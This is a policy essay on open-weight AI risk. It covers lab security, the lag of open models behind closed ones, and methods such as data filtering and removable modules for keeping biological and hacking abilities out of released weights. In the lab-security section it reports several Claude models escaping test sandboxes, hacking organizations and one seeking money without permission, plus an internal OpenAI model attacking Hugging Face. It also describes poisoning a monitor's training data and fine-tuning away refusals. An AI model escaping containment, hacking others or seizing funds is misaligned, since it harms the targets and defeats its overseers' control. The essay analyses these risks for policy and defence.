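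Toner instead proposes treating the gap between the best models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Preparing for cyberattacks could mean helping power and water companies improve their security and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. Preparing for biological threats could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing drugs that work against many viruses, and stockpiling protective equipment. Project Glasswing used such a buffer to give selected defenders a head start.

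Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had made a similar case a year earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, arguing that controlling who gets AI becomes less feasible as more developers build advanced models, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. A week after Kimi K3 appeared, Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti, similarly wrote in the publication that trying to enforce a ban on Chinese open models would be futile, and that it would be better to prepare for a world in which powerful models are free to download.

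Toner presents the essay partly as a reply to Hendrycks and colleagues, and seems to overstate how much they differ. She describes them as wanting to keep dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely, but they call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" and want to use the time it gains to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment, which Toner also suggests. Toner supports limited efforts to delay the spread of dangerous abilities and thinks it valuable that open models trail the frontier. They still disagree about how much restriction is worth its drawbacks. Toner might consider a ban on publishing expert-virologist models useful even if it collapsed after two years, provided that people had spent that time preparing, whereas someone who wanted a permanent barrier would call it a failure.

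On this view, American support for open models is harmful only when it produces models more capable than those already public, because each such release leaves less time to prepare. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Anton Leicht made this point about a proposal for open models that would follow closely behind the American frontier. If they stayed four months behind, he said, the Americans would be "on a clock for every defensive operation". Achieving the Action Plan's goal of leading open models would have the same effect. Stronger lab security allows more time to prepare, since a thief who can't steal a model has to wait for a public one.

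The main weakness of Toner's approach is that the buffer may be too short. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the UK AI Security Institute's warning that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's best hacking abilities become available without safeguards. A software company can accomplish something in a few months, but developing drugs and rebuilding old hospital systems take years. In biology the buffer may start before the first dangerous model appears, because people can see a capability coming. Toner thought in 2025 that it had already started for models that could help novices make known pathogens. By the end of 2026, more than a year of that buffer had passed.

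Toner acknowledges that a new technique might make models that are already public much better at hacking, with no warning. If several dangers arrived together within a few years, Toner writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." The essay doesn't cover AI systems that escape human control. Although people have long experience of adapting to new weapons in the hands of criminals, they have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves.

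### Lab security and its allies

Safety advocates who are concerned about control have their own reasons to want secure laboratories, whatever they think of open weights. A member of the safety research organization Apollo Research argues in *Implications of the AI security gap* that even imperfect security reduces the number of groups that can steal a model. If a few governments do get hold of a dangerous model, they may at least guard it from everyone else, since foreign intelligence services would not want terrorists to have it either.

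Sabotaging an AI system may be easier than stealing its weights. Weights can take up terabytes, so a laboratory can make them hard to steal by limiting how much data leaves its network. It can't limit incoming data nearly as strictly, because training requires large amounts of outside data. An attacker could corrupt the data used to train the monitor, a second AI system that watches the main one for dangerous behavior. The Apollo essay argues that such an attack might do more damage at a company whose AI was well behaved, because the company would probably have fewer controls.

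The models themselves are another reason. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was not an isolated case. Anthropic later searched its records and found that several Claude models had escaped supposedly sealed test environments and hacked three organizations, beginning as early as April 2026. One tried to access money without permission. None of these models had to be published or stolen to cause trouble. The speaker in *Security*, the FAR.AI talk, argued that no system could contain a superintelligent model indefinitely, but that strong containment could allow time to find better solutions.

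Tests before release can miss this kind of danger because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. A company's most capable models are often unreleased, and Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that their theft could speed up cyberattacks or lead to new pandemics. The paper puts the leading companies' security at about SL3, a little higher than the guess in the FAR.AI talk but not enough to stop a capable state.

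Strict lab security would also hinder safety research, much of which consists of experiments on the newest models. Fewer people would have access to those models, approval would take longer, and researchers would face limits on the data they could take out. The Apollo essay calls this "a minimal price to pay" for a company building something that could cause extreme harm. Hendrycks and colleagues are less willing to accept it, at least for protection against superpowers. Safety advocates therefore don't all want the same level of security, although nearly all of them want more than laboratories have now.

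Many people who mainly want American companies to keep their lead over China also want frontier model weights secured. Safety advocates have a good case for working with them, because a well-guarded network protects the weights whatever the reason for building it. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* describes a similar alliance behind chip controls, which safety researchers, China hawks and protectionists support for different reasons. It adds that people may agree that fewer hands should control powerful AI without agreeing on whose.

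A company's motives can still affect which threats it guards against. A company that cares only about its intellectual property has good reason to stop a thief, but less reason to stop its own model from hacking others. The Action Plan's offer to help labs with security could cover misbehaving models, but the plan doesn't mention them. Safety advocates who join a campaign against theft will probably have to ask for containment and protection from sabotage as well.

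The alliance would come under more strain if an American company wanted to publish a dangerous model, such as one with an expert virologist's skill, and no Chinese developer had anything comparable. An ally who supported lab security for the sake of market share might welcome the release as a chance to win users around the world. The release would involve no theft, so the reason for the alliance would be gone. The safety advocates might also have weakened their own case. If they had spent years warning officials about American models in Chinese hands, the officials could easily conclude that an American company's decision to publish was no cause for concern.

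Toner makes a related criticism. She thinks some advocates talk about terrorists because their real fear, that AI will escape human control, sounds strange. Listeners then hear a demand for permanent restrictions, which the advocates may not want. Advocates run the same risk if they argue from competition with China when their real concern is a pandemic.

Such alliances can shift quickly, as they did in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Google signed the letter defending open weights, even though OpenAI had recently warned about powerful open models. This left Anthropic alone, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. OpenAI had not reversed its position, so this is weak evidence that allies will desert, but it suggests that they may go quiet when a cause becomes unpopular. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies signed a petition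 for tools to slow AI development, so people who disagreed about open weights could still cooperate on something else.

Working with such allies seems worthwhile as long as safety advocates don't have to keep quiet about open release in return. A laboratory's defenses will stay in place if the allies leave, but those defenses don't prevent the owner from publishing the weights, so advocates would have to win a limit on publication separately. That would probably be easier before any company has a dangerous open model ready, while nobody knows whose product the limit would stop.

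## How far open models lag behind the guarded frontier

Securing a model's weights keeps its abilities from others only until someone releases an equally capable open model. If the best open models trailed the best closed ones by five years, the government could welcome every open release and still guard abilities that nobody could download. Supporting open models and securing frontier weights conflict more as the gap narrows, because with a gap of only a week, a thief could wait for the open release and security would protect little more than the laboratory's sales. Most 2026 estimates put the gap between two and eight months, depending heavily on which abilities the evaluators tested.

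### Hacking ability

Evaluators measure the gap by testing an open model, finding the earliest closed model that did as well, and counting the time between their releases. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for hacking in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

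The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as vulnerability research and cryptography. The easiest 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest eight require more than ten years' experience in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February.

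The seven-month figure comes from "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. A run cost about $85 with Claude and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. AISI trusts this result less than the other because it has few such networks, and because a stalled attack may reflect poor planning rather than poor hacking skills.

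The estimate's main limitation is its date. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The open models it tested had caught up only with closed models from before those jumps, and AISI declined to predict whether later open models would make similar jumps.

GLM-5.3 followed that summer, and CAISI found it to be the most capable open model at hacking. At the end of September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview had arrived, five months after Anthropic announced it. Barry puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index of hacking ability. The estimates may differ because Fasano and colleagues looked at one skill, building a complete attack without human help, while an index averages several. By Barry's estimate, open models may not yet have fully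 matched the April jump.

### General ability

CAISI combines results from many tests into a single scale using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. A model 400 points ahead of another has ten times the odds of solving a given task, so if the weaker model solves it half the time, the stronger one solves it about 91% of the time. On this scale, CAISI (2026) found in the spring that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's general ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, a result consistent with the British finding on short tasks.

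The individual scores behind these averages vary widely. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview 93%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test. Developers can't train a model on unseen questions, so the private results are probably closer to the truth. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) adds that every benchmark is "a product of a particular era". An old test on which every new model does well will show no gap even if a large one exists.

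In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) report a similar average lag of four months since January 2026. Their research organization, Epoch AI, had found a three-month lag the previous October. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April, a score of 152, with a confidence interval of 148 to 159. GPT-5.5 came out three days later and scored 158, with an interval of 155 to 166. The intervals overlap, so a lag calculated from a single pair of models is only approximate.

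Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can finish. It estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But the trends depend on a few releases, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) shows no steady decline in the lag. It gives 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for its successor, K3.1 Pro.

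Raschka's figures, from December 3, are also the newest. They use an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on one scale. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because nobody had published the weights of a better model. The lag is therefore smallest on release day and grows daily until the next open release. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap including those models is probably wider than any of these figures.

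### Kimi K3 on its release

Kimi K3 shows how much the choice of test matters. When Moonshot announced it on July 16, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of web design and similar coding by Arena, a site where users compare models. It also ranked above Opus 4.8 in Arena's general ranking while costing 40% less. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* disputes that the gap has closed, but notes that GPT-5.6 Sol was only a week old at the time and Fable 5 about five weeks old.

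Moonshot AI's own results were less favorable. *Kimi K3*, its official description of the model, reports a score of 93.5 on GPQA Diamond, slightly above Fable 5. On CritPt, a test of research-level physics, K3 scores 23.4, compared with 28.6 for Fable 5 and 32.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Kimi K3 was further behind at hacking, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two institutes asked K3 to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. It scored 32%, better than GLM-5.2's 24%, but it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome. The strongest closed models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one run out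 of ten. The institutes took this to mean that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended network on its own once given a way in. These tests were preliminary, and K3's overall hacking score came from a single benchmark.

In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind the frontier in general, and more likely six. He thought the benchmarks overstated its abilities, partly because Moonshot had run all of them at maximum effort. He added that models now improve more in a month than they used to. The gap in ability can therefore grow even as the lag in months shrinks. If the length of software tasks that closed models can finish doubles every four months, as scaling01 estimates, a model six months behind handles tasks about a third as long. If the doubling took eight months, it would handle tasks about 60% as long.

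General ability is also a poor guide to hacking ability, which is what worries governments. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, while K3 was further from it. A rule based on overall scores would have treated K3 as far more dangerous than GLM-5.2, though it was only modestly better at hacking.

### American open models and marginal risk

American open models have trailed Chinese ones since the Action Plan appeared. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's GPT-OSS scored 141 in August 2025, against 146 for a Qwen model that Alibaba had released less than two weeks earlier. The best American open model in December 2026 is Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on December 1. Raschka puts it 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

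Amazon (2026) reports mostly similar results. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads Ergo on eight of nine public benchmarks, sometimes by a tiny margin. Ergo leads on three tests that Amazon built from its own business tasks and kept out of training. These tests are hard to cheat on, but Amazon chose the tasks, and they may suit its model. Both open models are far behind Claude Fable 5.2 on the longest tasks, where it scores 72.6, Ergo scores 20.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 13.1. But Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Fable 5.2 on DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, by 77.9 to 75.2.

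Ergo probably adds little risk, because a stronger model from Moonshot had been available for anyone to download for nearly a month when Amazon published it. An attacker might still prefer Ergo for tasks it does better, or because it is faster and slightly cheaper to run. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized processors for running Kimi K3, so a weaker model that runs on ordinary equipment could add risk by reaching people who can't use the stronger one.

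The risk would increase if the policy of promoting open models succeeded, by an amount that depends on how capable American open models became. On Raschka's scale, Ergo scores 323, Kimi K3.1 Pro 337 and Fable 5.2, the best closed model on sale, 368. An American open model that scored 340 would be the best open model, but it would add very little to what Moonshot had already released and so do little to undermine the guarding of closed weights. One that scored 368 would undermine it much more, because anyone could download a model that matched the best closed one on sale.

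### What preventing a theft is worth

Suppose a laboratory starts selling a closed model with a new hacking ability on January 1, and spies would steal the weights that day if they could. Their only other way to get the ability is to wait for an open model that has it. Preventing the theft keeps the ability from them until May 1 if open models lag by four months, or until August 1 if they lag by seven.

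An unexpectedly good open model that cut the gap by two months would reduce the value of preventing theft by half if the gap had been four months, and by a little over a quarter if it had been seven. The timing of the theft also matters, because the estimates count from the day a closed model goes on sale, and the company may have used it internally for months before then.

| Months for which prevention withholds the ability | Gap of 4 months | Cut to 2 | Gap of 7 months | Cut to 5 |
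|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft 3 months before the model goes on sale | 7 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Theft on the day it goes on sale | 4 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Theft 2 months after it goes on sale | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

The two lost months affect more than the spies, because an open release reaches every attacker. A hospital that needs three months to replace its vulnerable machines would finish in time if the gap were four months, but not if it were two.

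### Who is delayed

The open–closed gap also changes the results of Commey's model of who waits longest when a developer withholds an AI model. Besides waiting times, the model compares the total welfare under four policies: keeping the AI model closed, giving it to selected defenders before publishing it, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with almost none. The welfare from a policy r is

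W(r) = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

where b is the benefit at time t, H is the expected harm, and ρ is a discount rate that makes later effects count for less. I is a one-time cost that reflects, among other things, the fact that nobody can recall published weights. Harm depends partly on how far attackers' capabilities exceed defenders', and a large excess does disproportionate damage. Misuse by opportunists adds to it. Defenders count for more when many of them work independently, because they cover different software.

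With Commey's starting values, the best policy is to give selected defenders the AI model for 1.72 years and then publish it. Publishing at once with safeguards is a close second, and permanent closure is well behind. Commey's inputs are illustrative and the head start was capped at two years, so the 1.72-year result is not a recommendation. Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, the head start in 31%, closure in 18% and publishing with few safeguards in 7%. When Commey widened the input ranges, closure rose to 32%, just below publishing with safeguards at 33%. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and don't measure how likely each policy is to be right.

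The central result is that withholding a model gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access over defenders if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster. Even then, release may help attackers more, because the model may be more useful to them. If a model has usefulness q to a group that finds substitutes at rate λ, releasing it raises the group's expected capability t years later by q × e^(−λt). Commey sets q at 1.10 for sophisticated attackers and 0.95 for defenders, with starting substitution rates of 0.95 a year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders. With these values, release adds 0.68 to attackers' expected capability and 0.67 to defenders' after six months. After a year, it adds 0.43 for attackers and 0.47 for defenders. Release adds more for defenders only after about seven months, not counting any benefit from how many defenders there are.

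Commey's calculation can be extended to include a new open model, which reaches every group on the same day. If an equivalent open model is certain to appear after g years, withholding a model delays a group's access by (1 − e^(−λg))/λ years on average. With a gap of four months, sophisticated attackers wait 3.4 months, compared with 12.6 without the open model, and defenders wait 3.6 months, compared with 17.1. The attackers' average advantage shrinks from four and a half months to about four days, or to 11 days if the gap is seven months.

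A short gap therefore weakens both the criticism that withholding frontier models leaves ordinary defenders far behind foreign spies and the argument that it keeps the models from spies for long. Withholding mainly delays opportunistic attackers, who wait nearly the full four to seven months.

Commey also points out that the lag between two releases doesn't measure how long a particular group takes to get a usable substitute. A small hospital may be unable to run an open model that a criminal group with rented processors can use the day it is released.

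### Distillation

Distillation can also narrow the gap, however well laboratories guard their weights. A developer sends many questions and tasks to a stronger closed model through ordinary customer accounts, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones.

The administration's accusations against Chinese laboratories don't show how much of their progress depends on distillation. Mowshowitz thought that K3 was "somewhat distilled", and that it was closer to the frontier in post-training, which teaches a model to carry out tasks well, than in pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. That pattern fits distillation, which helps most with post-training, but a developer with good engineers and too few chips might also produce it.

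The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. One plausible reason is that closed models usually refuse to write working attacks for ordinary customers, so a developer that trains a model on their answers finds few examples to copy. If so, these refusals keep a dangerous skill from other companies' models as well as from the customer who asked. The later success of GLM-5.3 suggests that this protection doesn't last long. Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, so Z.ai probably didn't learn to build attacks from it, though it could have drawn on other closed models.

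The speed of the catch-up is also ambiguous evidence of distillation. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 after 64 days, which left Moonshot little time to collect Fable 5.1's answers, train on them and test the result. Moonshot had probably done most of the work before Fable 5.1 went on sale. Distillation may have helped at the end, but it is unlikely to explain the whole advance. Stopping it would probably widen the gap without restoring the long lead that American officials once assumed.

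### What lab security still protects

Guarding the weights of a model that is already on sale is more valuable when attackers could otherwise steal them easily. In Commey's model, the rate at which a group finds substitutes is the sum of its rates for each route, including theft, distillation and foreign releases. Suppose theft contributes 0.25 of the sophisticated attackers' total rate of 0.95 a year, and an open model arrives after four months in any case. Eliminating theft then delays these attackers by only about four days on average. But if an intelligence service could steal the weights in a month on average, eliminating theft would delay it by about 2.6 months. Few laboratories seem able to stop a determined state, so the larger figure may be closer to the truth for the most capable spies.

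Security protects unreleased models for longer, because outsiders can't distill a model they can't query, and any months of internal use add to the usual lag. Unreleased models can also be especially dangerous. OpenAI's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, which Commey cites, found that an internal research model was mainly responsible.

Security also protects research methods, which can improve every later model. If a developer that publishes its work stole these methods, the theft would narrow the gap between open and closed models for everyone.

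Security may also matter more in biology, but these estimates don't show how far open models lag there. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results. CAISI measured how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. Open models could be two months or two years behind in helping someone make a pathogen, and a two-year lag would make the case for guarding weights much stronger.

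Even a short delay recurs with each new model. A laboratory that stays secure for three years keeps thieves about four months behind for all three, as long as its own models keep improving and the gap doesn't shrink. Four months is a modest advantage over a foreign army, which may have spent those years building its own models. The delay is more useful to people who repair software, because it gives them those months to fix flaws before each new hacking ability becomes public.

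## Whether dangerous abilities can be kept out of released weights

An open model that matches a closed one ends the head start provided by lab security only if it also has the closed model's dangerous abilities. If a developer could publish a model that wrote good code and answered most scientific questions but couldn't help someone make a pathogen, the government could welcome its release and still guard the version that could. Researchers have made progress toward this in biology since the Action Plan appeared, but their protections still take few resources to remove, and there is little evidence that anything similar would work for hacking.

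### Why refusals don't survive release

Developers usually make a model safer near the end of its training by rewarding it for declining dangerous requests. This teaches the model to decline but leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights. Someone with the weights can train the model further until it stops declining, which takes far less data and computing power than the original training.

Developers of closed models also run separate programs that screen requests and answers. A developer can publish these programs alongside the weights, but anyone running the model can switch the programs off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

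An attacker can skip the retraining and download a model that someone else has altered. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosts thousands of models whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards, and that hundreds of such versions of GPT-OSS have appeared. Refusals can also weaken by accident when a business trains a model on its own documents. In an open model, refusals still have some value because they stop people who use the original version and won't look for another, but those people are unlikely to include anyone with the patience to make a biological weapon.

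Some researchers have tried to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which they call unlearning, but the results have been poor. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undo the existing techniques. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of text.) Unlearning seems to change the model's behavior superficially while leaving most of the ability in place, so more training can bring it back.

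### OpenAI's tests of GPT-OSS

If anyone can remove a model's refusals, it makes sense to test the model without them before release. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it published GPT-OSS. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers trained the larger version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

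Removing the refusals was easy and did little harm to the model's general abilities. For biology, the team then gave the model specialist data and more practice with a web browser. The released model refused to answer a set of written questions about creating biological threats and so scored zero, while the altered model scored higher than the human experts. The altered model did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

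The team compared the altered GPT-OSS with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered GPT-OSS beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On outside tests, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1.

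Training the model on 264 practice hacking challenges made little difference, with gains on professional-level challenges falling within the margin of error. Neither the model nor o3 could get through any of five simulated networks without hints. OpenAI concluded in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that the altered model did not reach the High level in either field.

The comparison probably overstated what GPT-OSS added to the risk from open models, since the team hadn't given the competing open models the same dangerous training. On the other hand, the altered model might have been stronger if the team had restored the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

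More fundamentally, such a test can help a developer decide whether to publish a model, but it doesn't make the model safer. GPT-OSS passed because it was not very capable. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology, so an open model of that ability would presumably have failed. Any company that tries to lead in open models will eventually build one that fails, and will then have to remove the dangerous ability or withhold the weights.

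### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested this with texts related to biological threats. A program first flagged the roughly 8% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list of warning words. A small AI model could then select which of those to discard, though the strictest version of the filter discarded them all. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

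The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, or weights. On a biology test in which a model judged each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance, yet they kept their general knowledge. The team then tried to teach them the missing material by training them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by earlier methods.

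That is a large improvement from a very low base. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount". *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker who already had suitable texts could reverse the safeguard for less than $100 of computing.

Collecting the texts may be the bigger obstacle for an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues used a dataset of fairly harmless material for their attack, and the collection it belongs to cost more than $200,000 to make, including its tests. But much of the relevant science is in published papers, which an attacker can still read after a developer removes them from the training data.

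A filtered model can still use information it is given. The filtered models did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer, so an attacker might get around the filter by letting the model search the web. Combining filtering with an older safeguard kept the models from using a supplied passage, but no combination withstood both further training and a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the right paper gets little extra help from the model. That is true of an expert, but a novice may need the model to explain the paper.

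Later research confirms that filtering works better than unlearning and suggests that it becomes more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the model did as well as an ordinary one trained with about 1/30 of the compute.

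In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026) filtered the data and also, every 50 steps, trained the model to do worse on some of the documents they had removed. In a model with about a billion parameters, an attacker then needed 20 times as much medical text to restore the lost knowledge as with filtering alone. In their smallest model, the attacker needed three times as much.

Twenty times as much was still only 2.1 million tokens, about 0.01% of what the model had processed in training. The advantage over Rathi and Radford's method on medical questions had also disappeared by the end of the attack.

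The most discouraging result comes from Maiwald and colleagues, who studied models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Scientists use such models to predict, for instance, the effects of mutations. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse with viruses and barely affected their other abilities. But further training on the missing sequences, most of which are public, restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters. In a model with 650 million parameters, restoring performance on the proteins of dangerous pathogens cost about $4 to $6 at the same prices.

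The cost of restoring a filtered ability rises with the size of the model. If it kept rising in proportion, restoring one to Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to CNAS, would cost about $74,000. This is a very rough guess, because language models differ from protein models, but a state or a well-funded terrorist group could easily pay that much.

Filtering therefore makes misuse harder mainly for opportunists with little money or skill, the same group that withholding a model delays most. Even this protection may not last, because one skilled person could restore the ability and publish the modified model.

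### Removable modules

A developer that filters out virology must also train a second model, one that knows virology, for the vaccine laboratories that need it. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic and AE Studio, a consulting and research company, published a possible way to avoid training two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules.

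GRAM adds a small module to the model for each sensitive subject. During training, the model learns from ordinary text in the usual way. When it processes a virology paper, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the text. The module's weights always change, while in the main experiment the general weights changed only about half the time. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in the module, which the developer can later delete. With four modules, each kept or deleted, one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model.

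The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module was about as effective as filtering at removing the knowledge, and GRAM took a fifth of the computing needed to train five separately filtered models.

GRAM did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete. After the team removed half of the labels marking texts as sensitive, the filtered models predicted sensitive text as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training, while the GRAM models did only as well as one that had completed 60%. This could matter a good deal in practice, because no developer can label trillions of words perfectly.

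The removal also held up when the team tried to retrain the model, but the test was mild, using about half a million tokens per subject, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues had used. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power would recover some of the knowledge. Their largest model had 5 billion parameters, and they measured how well it predicted text, not whether it could do anything dangerous.

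The removal worked better in relative terms as models grew, but Roland and colleagues add in a summary of the work that larger models are still better than smaller ones, in absolute terms, at the subjects they are supposed to have lost. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a forerunner of GRAM and predicts that this method, like filtering, would not stop a model from using dangerous information that a user supplies. The same is probably true of GRAM. Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

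If GRAM worked at full scale, it would suit the two-tier view, because one training run could give a company both a complete model to guard and a reduced one to publish. But a thief would need to steal only the missing modules, which could be added to the public model to restore the complete one. In the main experiment, each module was about 6% of the size of the whole model, and a smaller file is easier to smuggle out of a network.

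### Why hacking is harder to separate than biology

All of these methods require a developer to identify the texts that teach the dangerous ability. This is fairly easy in biology, because making a pathogen requires precise facts about particular viruses and techniques. Those facts appear in a small share of documents, and a programmer or a lawyer rarely needs them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why filtering works for scientific knowledge but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text.

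Even in biology, data filtering has to be thorough. OpenAI cut several sources of biology data for GPT-OSS roughly in half, and Wallace and colleagues found that this had no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that removing a whole scientific field gives more durable protection than removing a narrow topic within it. But it also removes more useful knowledge, such as the virology a model would need to help develop a vaccine.

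Hacking depends more on general skill than on rare facts. Even if a developer removed every text about hacking from the training data, the model would still learn how programs work and how they fail from ordinary code. Removing the code as well would ruin the model for programming.

The tests of GPT-OSS support this view. When the altered model failed at hacking, it was usually because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too soon. A developer that fixes these general weaknesses to improve office work will probably also make the model better at hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 and several other public models could spot many of the same software flaws as Claude Mythos, which stood out for combining flaws into working attacks on its own. That presumably takes planning and persistence, which customers want from any agent.

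Programming and hacking ability are not perfectly linked, as Kimi K3's relative weakness at hacking showed. A developer might slow the growth of hacking ability by leaving practice at building attacks out of training, though probably not for long, given how soon GLM-5.3 followed.

GRAM's results for cybersecurity don't settle whether dangerous abilities can be kept out of released weights. The team trained the module on academic security papers and measured how well the model predicted such papers. A model could predict them poorly and still be able to break into a network. Anthropic acknowledges that some abilities may be "so entangled with general knowledge" that no method can separate them cleanly.

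### A condition on public computing

The Action Plan promises startups and researchers better access to computing but does not address how they will release what they build. The government could require developers who use public computing to train open models above some level of ability to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of them from the start. Developers would also have to show, through tests like OpenAI's, how much it would cost to put that knowledge back.

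Two proposals come close to a condition on computing. According to AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*, the company's Judd Rosenblatt argued in The Wall Street Journal that America should build the world's most capable open model and remove the dangerous abilities before release. Hedlin wants the government to pay, on delivery, for American open models that meet standards of safety and performance. Amodei called modular training promising in his July reply to the open letter.

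AE Studio, which has a stake in the method, writes that a GRAM model held up "even when attackers tried to train it back in". That description is generous, since the experiment used only half a million tokens. A government that adopted the condition now would get a modest obstacle and possibly better research on how to strengthen it.

The condition would have few direct drawbacks, because filtering takes little computing and doesn't seem to harm general knowledge. It would mostly burden biologists, many of whom work at the universities that public computing is meant to help. They could apply for an unfiltered model or a missing module, but they would then depend on somebody's permission. The condition makes sense only for biology, because extending it to hacking would do far more harm. It would probably produce a poor programming assistant, and it would worsen the problem Brookings raised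 about guardrails that stop defenders from patching flaws.

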